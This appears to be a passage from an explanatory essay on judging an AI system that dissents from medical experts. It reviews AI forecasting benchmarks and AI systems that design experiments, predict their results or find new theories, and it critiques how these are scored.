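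The director would most like a record of experts and AI systems forecasting the same events at the same time. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has begun to provide one for American politics. It compares forecasts from the AI systems of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of a Metaculus crowd and, for six events, with those of experts. Six events are far too few to draw conclusions from, but repeating the exercise every few months would build such a record.

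### Forecasts of scientific advances

Most questions in these contests concern politics, business and markets. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether six language models could anticipate scientific advances. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, taken from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and prominent sources on AI research.

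OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when asked which of four methods had worked for advances published after its training data ended. It was right 49.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would occur by a given date. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering no would have scored 57%.

The yes-or-no result is more relevant to the director's problem, because he wants to know whether the drug works at all, and a question about which method succeeded already implies that one did. But there are problems with how Wu and colleagues built the yes-or-no questions.

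The true statements came from the abstracts of published papers. GPT-4o made the false ones by altering true statements, for example by adding a condition, and another model checked that the abstract no longer supported them. One abstract said that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the supporting oxide in certain catalysts. The altered question was whether anyone would show this "for particle sizes below 2 nm", and the official answer was no.

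With full access to the web, GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to notice the added condition, and they may well be right. But the abstract gives no particle size, so it can't show that the altered statement is false. Even if it could, another laboratory might have published the result in time.

The effect on the scores seems to be large. Even when GPT-5.4 could look up the answers online, it got only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 95.6% of the multiple-choice ones. Its Brier score was about 0.02 on the true statements and about 0.5 on the altered ones. A model that can look up the answers doesn't need to forecast them, so the yes-or-no scores must also depend on something besides forecasting ability, either the model's attention to detail or errors in the answer key.

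The 57% benchmark is also doubtful. It is the share of altered statements in the set (3,656 of 6,411), but Wu and colleagues describe a model's score as an average over the original and altered versions, with chance at 50%. If the two versions count equally, always answering no would also score 50%, and GPT-5.4 did about as well as a coin toss rather than worse.

Selection is another problem, because every unaltered statement describes something that really happened. Outside the benchmark, very few claims that specific come true by a particular month. GPT-5.4 sensibly doubted one result about opioid drugs for this reason, but lost the point. Selection could also explain part of the finding that all six models predicted dates that were too late. If scientists solve ten equally hard problems at a rate of one a year, a benchmark that closes after two years includes only the first two solutions,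 and a reasonable forecast of five or six years looks late for both.

Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. The questions are therefore answerable, although some participants may have partly remembered the papers despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how current systems would do.

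Even GPT-5.4 is no longer new. Wu and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.8, though they use its score on a computer-use benchmark to resolve one of their forecasting questions. The 49.1% is therefore weak evidence about today's best systems, and it provides no evidence about their dissent from experts, because CUSP includes no expert forecasts.

### Carrying a record from one field to another

The director may have to decide about a cardiology claim from a system whose record is mostly in politics and markets. He should be cautious, partly because such a record depends heavily on fresh news. On the 64 live markets, Bridgewater's system scored 0.100 with its search tools and 0.361 without them, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Reading more news, and sooner, is an advantage in forecasting an election. In the heart drug dispute, both sides have read the same trials, so the system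 would have to be better at interpreting evidence, and election forecasts hardly test that.

Developers of AI forecasting systems get much more feedback from political questions than from medical disputes. A start-up can wipe its system's memory, give it old news, see how it would have forecast events that have since resolved, and change the instructions until the forecasts improve. It can practise on thousands of resolved political questions, but there are far fewer resolved disputes in which an outsider rejected a medical guideline, and most took years to settle. The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

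Predicting no change also often scores well on news questions, which is why the simple no-change algorithm did so well in the existential risk tournament. A system that rejects a scientific consensus is usually predicting a surprise, so its score on questions where nothing changed is little help in judging its dissent.

Alur and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to others. In the existential risk tournament, the experts beat the superforecasters on AI progress but lost to them on climate technology. AI systems' performance also appears to vary by domain. Astral Codex Ten guessed in July 2026 that bots were very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere. The models in CUSP chose the right method 65% of the time in environmental science and 48% of the time in chemistry.

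The director could measure this unevenness by calculating the best weight *w* separately for each field in which the system has a record. If the weights were 0.30 in politics, 0.35 in economics and 0.33 in public health, about a third would be a reasonable starting weight for cardiology. Weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 would have much the same average, but he could infer almost nothing from it about a new field. A record of forecasting trial results or laboratory findings would be a closer match for cardiology than a record in any of these three fields.

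Anyone relying on an AI forecaster's record should decide whether it applies to a new question before seeing the system's answer. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause in which his movement had invested heavily. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He concluded that the question was probably outside the range of what they were good at, then admitted that this was "a bad look" in an article about other people's failure to trust AI forecasters. He may have been right, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can make the same excuse.

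### Software that writes and resolves the questions

Estimating each field's weight accurately would take thousands of questions. Bridgewater's 1,610 left a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Writing and resolving so many by hand would be slow, and FutureSearch has tried to automate the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company analyses. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected those that looked trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, and removing duplicates left 1,499. A few months later, three AI agents looked up each outcome, and a different model assessed the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

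An expert then checked a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four mistakes. The software had recorded the wrong outcome for two questions and answered two others that it should have cancelled because the data didn't exist. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the software makes an error on 4.9% of questions, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

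Outside forecasters rated the quality of a separate sample of 149 questions that had passed the automatic filters. They judged 25 trivial (16.8%) and 12 flawed (8.1%), which together make up about a quarter of the sample. The paper reports that 122 were acceptable, but this is probably a misprint for 112, which fits both the sample size and the paper's own figure of 75.2%.

Error rates like these do little harm when the two sides forecast 70% and 50%, but they would ruin a test of rare events. If the software wrongly recorded a "yes" for one in a hundred events that didn't happen, a disaster with a true frequency of 1% would appear to happen 2% of the time. One with a true frequency of 0.1% would appear to happen 1.1% of the time, so a tenfold disagreement between the two sides would look less than twofold.

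A person can correct this by checking every "yes". Bosse and colleagues found that checking took an average of 13 minutes a question. Out of 1,000 questions about 1% risks, the software would record about 20 positive outcomes, which a person could check in under five hours. Checking the full set of 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours.

One person could resolve the 36 questions needed for a dispute between forecasts of 70% and 50% in a working day. Getting experts to forecast them would take longer. If ten cardiologists each spent ten minutes on each question, that would be 60 hours of work, and 1,000 questions would take nearly 1,700 hours. AI forecasts are much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

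That makes the rule affordable for a national guideline, where a wrong decision could cost hundreds of millions of euros, but probably too expensive for a disagreement that affects only one hospital. An AI system could lower the cost by guessing the panel's answers, so that the cardiologists only forecast outcomes on which a large gap is likely. The panel should still forecast a random selection of the other outcomes, in case the guesses are wrong.

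Generating questions automatically doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes, and so far it has produced few scientific questions. FutureSearch's questions are mostly about regulation, government, markets, diplomacy and court cases, because the agents started from the news. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this emphasis. Starting from registered clinical trials might produce more useful questions for the director, but someone who understands the heart drug dispute would still have to say which results the two sides should disagree about.

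## Experiments designed, and results predicted, by AI systems

The dissenting system might do that job itself. If it understands the heart drug dispute well enough to reject the cardiologists' view, it should be able to identify which experiment would distinguish the two views and predict its result. Recent AI systems are fairly good at choosing informative experiments, at least in simulations, but much worse at predicting results.

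### How a system chooses an experiment

Most of these systems work in roughly the same way. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, illustrate it with a drug that slows down an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it may attach somewhere else on the enzyme. With some invented numbers, a system could tackle the question like this:

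1. A language model proposes hypotheses and writes each one as an equation. If the drug competes, the reaction rate might be 100S / (2 + S), where S is the amount of the molecule. If it attaches elsewhere, the rate might be 50S / (1 + S).
2. Statistical software adjusts the constants in each equation to fit the measurements so far, and gives each hypothesis a probability. Suppose both fit equally well and get 50% each.
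3. Each equation predicts the result of every candidate experiment. At S = 0.1 they predict rates of 4.8 and 4.5, and at S = 10 they predict 83 and 45.
4. The system picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. If measurements are typically off by 10%, a measurement at S = 0.1 offers about 0.04 bits. One at S = 10 offers nearly a full bit, enough to settle the question.
5. After the experiment, the software updates the probabilities. The language model sees where the equations fit badly, and can propose new ones.

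In the Model Discovery Agent, Murphy uses a language model only to propose hypotheses. Numerical software does the fitting, calculates the probabilities and chooses the experiments. He tested the agent on three kinds of simulated system.

| Simulated system | What the agent can choose | Experiments provided | Experiments chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions (57 versions) | Seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity | 3 | 22 |
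| Diabetes patients (30) | Meals and insulin doses, from a menu of 48 | 2 | 4 |
| Nerve cells (6) | Electrical pulses, from a menu of 90 | 2 | 8 |

Given the same number of experiments, the agent predicted results under untried conditions better than language models that forecast them directly. It also outperformed LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier AI system for running experiments, on the enzymes.

Much of that advantage came from analysing the data well rather than from choosing good experiments. When Murphy gave a language model the same data his agent had collected, the model's forecasts were still worse than the agent's. For one nerve cell, equations that ignored the cell's randomness had nearly 20 times the error of equations that included it, although both used the same ten recordings.

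The agent also had an advantage on the enzymes because its initial list of hypotheses included nine standard mechanisms. Nine of the 57 simulated reactions followed a standard mechanism, so the correct mechanism for those nine was apparently on the list before the first experiment. In one harder case, the agent found the true equation but attached three unnecessary factors to it, and still predicted well enough to pass. In another, it chose the wrong equation, and LLM-AutoSciLab's predictions were better.

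Yuh and colleagues gave their system fewer hints. On three of their four sets of simulated problems, they replaced the names of the variables and didn't say what the problem was about. Their system finished with a lower prediction error than its rivals on all four sets.

A separate test measured how well a language model judges hypotheses. Everyone got the same 20 randomly chosen observations and 12 candidate equations, one of which was correct.

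| Method | Prediction error (direct forecast = 1) | Chose the correct equation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model forecasts directly | 1.00 | – |
| Language model picks an equation and sets its constants | 0.61 | 79% |
| Language model picks an equation, software sets its constants | 0.37 | 79% |
| Software does both | 0.21 | 85% |

So an AI system's own opinion of which hypothesis the data support is worth less than a calculation on the same data. (The pattern isn't uniform. On one of the four sets, letting software pick the equation lowered the share of correct choices from 90% to 79%.)

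Yuh and colleagues compared their method of choosing experiments with random choice on two of the sets. On the enzyme problems, the chosen experiments led to a lower final error. On problems about forces and motion, they reduced the error much sooner, but the random experiments had nearly caught up by the end. Reducing the error sooner matters more when each experiment is expensive, as clinical trials are.

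### Does it save a third of the experiments?

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the saving in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They used published biological data about how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. In each round, the system gets a hypothesis, such as "drug D makes gene G less active in cell line C", and a list of 16 related experiments whose results are hidden. It picks an experiment, receives the result, updates its belief and picks again.

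Igoe and colleagues trained a small open model, Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities, and a second model to generate possible outcomes for each experiment. The two models together chose experiments by expected information gain, and needed roughly 30–40% fewer of them than random selection to reach a given degree of belief in the right answer.

The claim is accurate, but random choice is a weak baseline. When Igoe and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 5 which experiment to look at next, it did only slightly worse than their system. Nobody ran new experiments, because choosing one meant revealing a result already in a database.

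Their other headline figure shows a larger lead for their system. The first experiment it chose yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 for any model simply asked to choose, and 0.023 for random choice. But they measured those bits by how much the result changed the beliefs of a version of Ibis0, and their own tests show that this version updates its beliefs about 2.4 times as much as the evidence justifies. An experiment can therefore score well because Ibis0 overreacts to the result. How quickly the system approaches the right answer is a better guide, and by that measure its lead over Claude was small.

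Igoe and colleagues also assume that every experiment costs the same, so cost wouldn't lead their system to run a cheap study of old records before an expensive trial.

### New experiments on people

Some AI systems have collected new data rather than relying only on simulators and databases. Psychology is a convenient field to start with because software can write an experiment, recruit volunteers online and get results within an hour.

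In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied which sequences of coin flips look random to people. HTTHHHTH looks more random to most people than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. Their system drew up 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, ranked them by expected information gain, and asked volunteers which sequence in each of the top-ranked pairs looked more random. It ran nine experiments with 40 people each, and data collection took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment. If each volunteer received $5, payments for all nine would have totaled $1,800.

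The nine experiments made up three separate runs, all starting from the same four published theories. Each run ended with a theory that fitted people's answers better than those four did, though only slightly better in the third run. On the pooled data, the best new theory accounted for 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained, compared with about 70% for the best of the four.

But the runs produced different explanations. The explanation from the first two was that people compare a sequence with a mental picture of a typical random one. The explanation from the third was that people judge how likely a fair coin is to have produced the sequence. The two theories predict much the same answers, so the experiments couldn't distinguish them. A system that had run only once might have reported its explanation confidently. The director should therefore ask any dissenting AI system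 to repeat its work from scratch and report how often it reaches the same conclusion.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, AutoCog, which studies how people choose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers supply two rival theories. A language model designs an experiment for which the theories predict different results, the system recruits volunteers, and a language model then revises or replaces whichever theory did worse. One run of five cycles used ten experiments and 250 people.

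In a second run, AutoCog proposed that people pay less attention to an extra point as ratings get higher, so the difference between 0 and 1 matters more to them than the difference between 4 and 5. Jagadish and colleagues then preregistered three predictions and tested them on new volunteers.

- On choices designed to separate the new theory from three older ones, people's answers matched the new theory more often, by between 26 and 36 percentage points.
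- When one product had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had a one-point advantage high on the scale, people preferred the first 58% of the time. If all points counted equally, it would have been 50%.
- Raising all the relevant ratings by the same amount should have weakened people's preference. It fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 6.1 points, so there may have been no effect.

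The first two results are good evidence against the older theories. However, the winning theory's strongest rival was another of AutoCog's own theories, that people merely sort ratings into good enough and not good enough. This rival had fitted the ten experiments of the second run as well as the winner had, but the follow-up did not test the two directly against each other.

The winning theory doesn't contradict what psychologists believe, either. Jagadish and colleagues call it a new fact about how people decide but acknowledge that it resembles prospect theory, a famous account of choice under risk in which each extra gain or loss matters less than the one before. AutoCog extended a familiar idea to a new kind of choice. Similarly, Prystawski and colleagues describe their system's theories as mostly conservative revisions of the ones it started with.

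Language models probably lean towards ideas that are common in their training data. Jagadish and colleagues tested this by giving AutoCog simulated volunteers who followed odd rules. AutoCog needed five cycles to work out that some volunteers alternated between the two options, and up to 20 when volunteers did the opposite of what most known strategies recommend. This is mildly encouraging for an AI dissenter, because the data eventually overcame the bias, but it also suggests that a system limited to a few cycles will tend to find the textbook answer.

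### Predicting the result beforehand

An AI system that can design a good experiment may not be able to predict its result. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology that researchers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a written description. Fifteen language models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts in the relevant fields got about 20%.

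The experts were better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. They also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they thought feasible. If every question fell into one of these two groups, an overall score of 20% would mean that the experts considered a fifth of the questions feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they were very confident and considered the question feasible.

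A hospital director could therefore more safely act on a confident prediction from a cardiologist than on one from these models, even though their average scores were similar. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and developers have released several generations since, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

Scores also depend heavily on the question format. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%, and the models were more often right when they were more confident. But a dissenting system has to produce its own prediction, which is much harder than choosing between two written results (models also did best on CUSP's multiple-choice questions).

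Newer models have been tested on biological data from Igoe and colleagues. After seeing the results of up to 16 related experiments, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the probability that a further result would support the hypothesis. Both ranked likely hypotheses above unlikely ones fairly well, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that results from answering 50% every time. One version of Ibis0 reached 0.177 after training.

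That training only partly carried over to new kinds of data. When Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its full performance, depending on which kind they left out. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it no longer assigned the high ones to the right hypotheses.

Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifiedLab*, describe a team of AI agents that works from a database of published research on perovskite solar cells, a promising but still unstable type. They say the system anticipated devices that researchers reported a year later. It also withholds claims that rest on unreliable data, such as claims about how long the cells last.

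But this test was retrospective and included only devices that somebody had built and thought worth publishing. Laboratories tend to follow existing research trends, so a system can anticipate next year's papers by extrapolating those trends.

### Tests in the laboratory

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI system called Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do it. Human researchers tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory. Robin then analysed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs. The best of them was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. According to FutureHouse, the project took about two and a half months.

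So the AI system chose the tests and people carried them out, at a speed that most laboratories would envy. But no panel of eye specialists had declared that ripasudil wouldn't work. Robin added a candidate to a long list, and the experiment tested an idea that experts had no strong reason to reject. (It also tested the drug on cells, and many drugs that work on cells do nothing for patients.)

A case involving Google's AI co-scientist came closer to a test of prediction. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent about ten years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had concluded that these pieces of DNA take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria and use them to get into new hosts. Before the team published this, Penadés put the question to the AI system, and within two days it listed the same explanation as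 its leading hypothesis. New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the team that already described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. The system still had to connect that paper to the question, but this was a much smaller step than it first appeared.

A more recent claim faces the same difficulty. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

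Both accounts could be true, because "helped" covers anything from suggesting the central idea to tidying up someone else's. How much credit Claude deserves depends on what it knew when it made each suggestion. If it correctly stated what the enzymes do, and only one uninformed guess in a thousand would have been right, that is strong evidence of insight. If the researchers had already told Claude the answer, its correct statement is no evidence of insight, because it would have been right either way and the likelihood ratio is 1.

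A dated record of every message and file that Claude received would settle most of this. Anthropic could also give the same model everything except the group's findings and see whether it makes the same suggestions. That test would work only if the findings weren't in the model's training data.

Finding an enzyme system that nobody knew about wouldn't have required Claude to contradict anyone, even if it had worked alone. The director needs cases in which experts gave an AI system's hypothesis a low probability in advance, and an experiment then showed whether the experts were right. Neither Robin's project nor the two psychology systems provide such a case.

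### When the experts' hypothesis is missing or misstated

All the systems that choose experiments by expected information gain calculate it over a list of hypotheses. Yuh and colleagues say that their system's probabilities apply only within its current list, which may not include the true hypothesis. In a dispute with experts, the list may also leave out the experts' view.

Suppose the AI system has two hypotheses about the heart drug, that it does nothing or that it works for three weeks and then stops. The system assigns each a probability of 50% and proposes a trial that counts deaths in the first three weeks. The trial has a 5% chance of showing a benefit if the drug does nothing and an 80% chance if it works at first. The expected information gain is 0.48 bits, which looks excellent. The trial shows a benefit, and the system reports a 94% probability that the drug stops working after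 three weeks.

But the cardiologists think the drug works all year, so they also gave the trial an 80% chance of showing a benefit. If the system had included their view on its list and given each of the three theories equal probability at the start, it would have ended with 48% on its own theory and 48% on theirs. The trial removed most of the system's uncertainty but did not test its disagreement with the panel.

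Looking for new hypotheses when the old ones fit badly wouldn't have helped here, because the system's preferred theory predicted the result well. The missing view would cause trouble only if somebody ran an experiment for which its prediction differed from those of the other views, and the system had no reason to propose one.

Misstating the experts' view can be worse than omitting it, because the experiment then appears to refute them. Suppose a panel believes that a drug mainly helps high-risk patients, but the AI system simplifies this to "the drug helps everyone equally" and proposes a trial in low-risk patients. A finding of little benefit would contradict the simplified version but be consistent with what the panel actually believes.

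| | Chance of a positive result | Expected information gain against the AI system's view | Likelihood ratio for the AI system after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system's own view | 5% | – | – |
| Panel's view, as the AI system states it | 80% | 0.48 bits | 4.75 |
| Panel's actual view | 10% | 0.007 bits | 1.06 |

(The gains assume that both views start at 50%.) The system would treat a negative result as clear evidence for its view, but the cardiologists would rightly be unpersuaded.

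Existing systems already run this risk. AUTO-PSYCH uses simplified versions of four theories from the literature, which Prystawski and colleagues describe as "not identical" to the originals, so a new theory that beats one of them may have beaten only the simplification. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether the code for a theory runs and predicts the data, but not whether it means the same as the theory in words. Code written to represent the cardiologists' view could likewise run perfectly and represent something that no cardiologist believes.

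A system can also drop the experts' view too early. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a small set of hypotheses and chooses experiments by how well they would tell those hypotheses apart. They wanted it to think like a person, and compared it with existing records of people playing guessing games.

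In one game, people who first see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to decide that the rule is "numbers around 30", and they stick to it even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. The system made the same mistake. When the researchers let it keep fewer hypotheses, it reproduced the stronger version of the mistake that distracted people make. A research system that keeps few hypotheses could also discard the panel's view after two unlucky results and never test it again. Murphy warns that trimming the list in his agent can remove a hypothesis that would have been useful later, and Yuh and colleagues have their system periodically reconsider discarded hypotheses. In a dispute, the simplest safeguard is to prevent the system from deleting the experts' hypothesis.

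The measure of information also needs to change. Yuh and colleagues count two kinds of information: which equation is right, and the values of the constants in each equation. Counting both makes sense if the aim is accurate prediction, but an experiment could score highly by measuring something nobody disputes. The director should count only the bits each experiment offers on the disputed question.

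Most importantly, the cardiologists should state their own view. The system can send them its twenty best experiments, then rank these again using the cardiologists' forecasts. The trial in low-risk patients would drop to the bottom of the list, because forecasts of 10% and 5% are almost the same.

If the system needs the panel's view as equations so that it can search through thousands of possible experiments, the panel should test the translation. It could write down its forecasts for a few imaginary trials that the system hasn't seen and compare them with the equations' predictions. Where they differ, the cardiologists should correct the equations themselves. AutoCog has a language model repair the losing theory, but if one repaired the cardiologists' theory, it might again produce something they don't believe.

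The cardiologists may disagree with one another. If their forecasts for a trial range from 10% to 80%, an average of 45%, for example, could be a forecast none of them believes, and a result might count against half of the panel and in favour of the rest. The system should then treat the panel as holding two or more hypotheses, and look for an experiment on which its own forecast differs from all of theirs.
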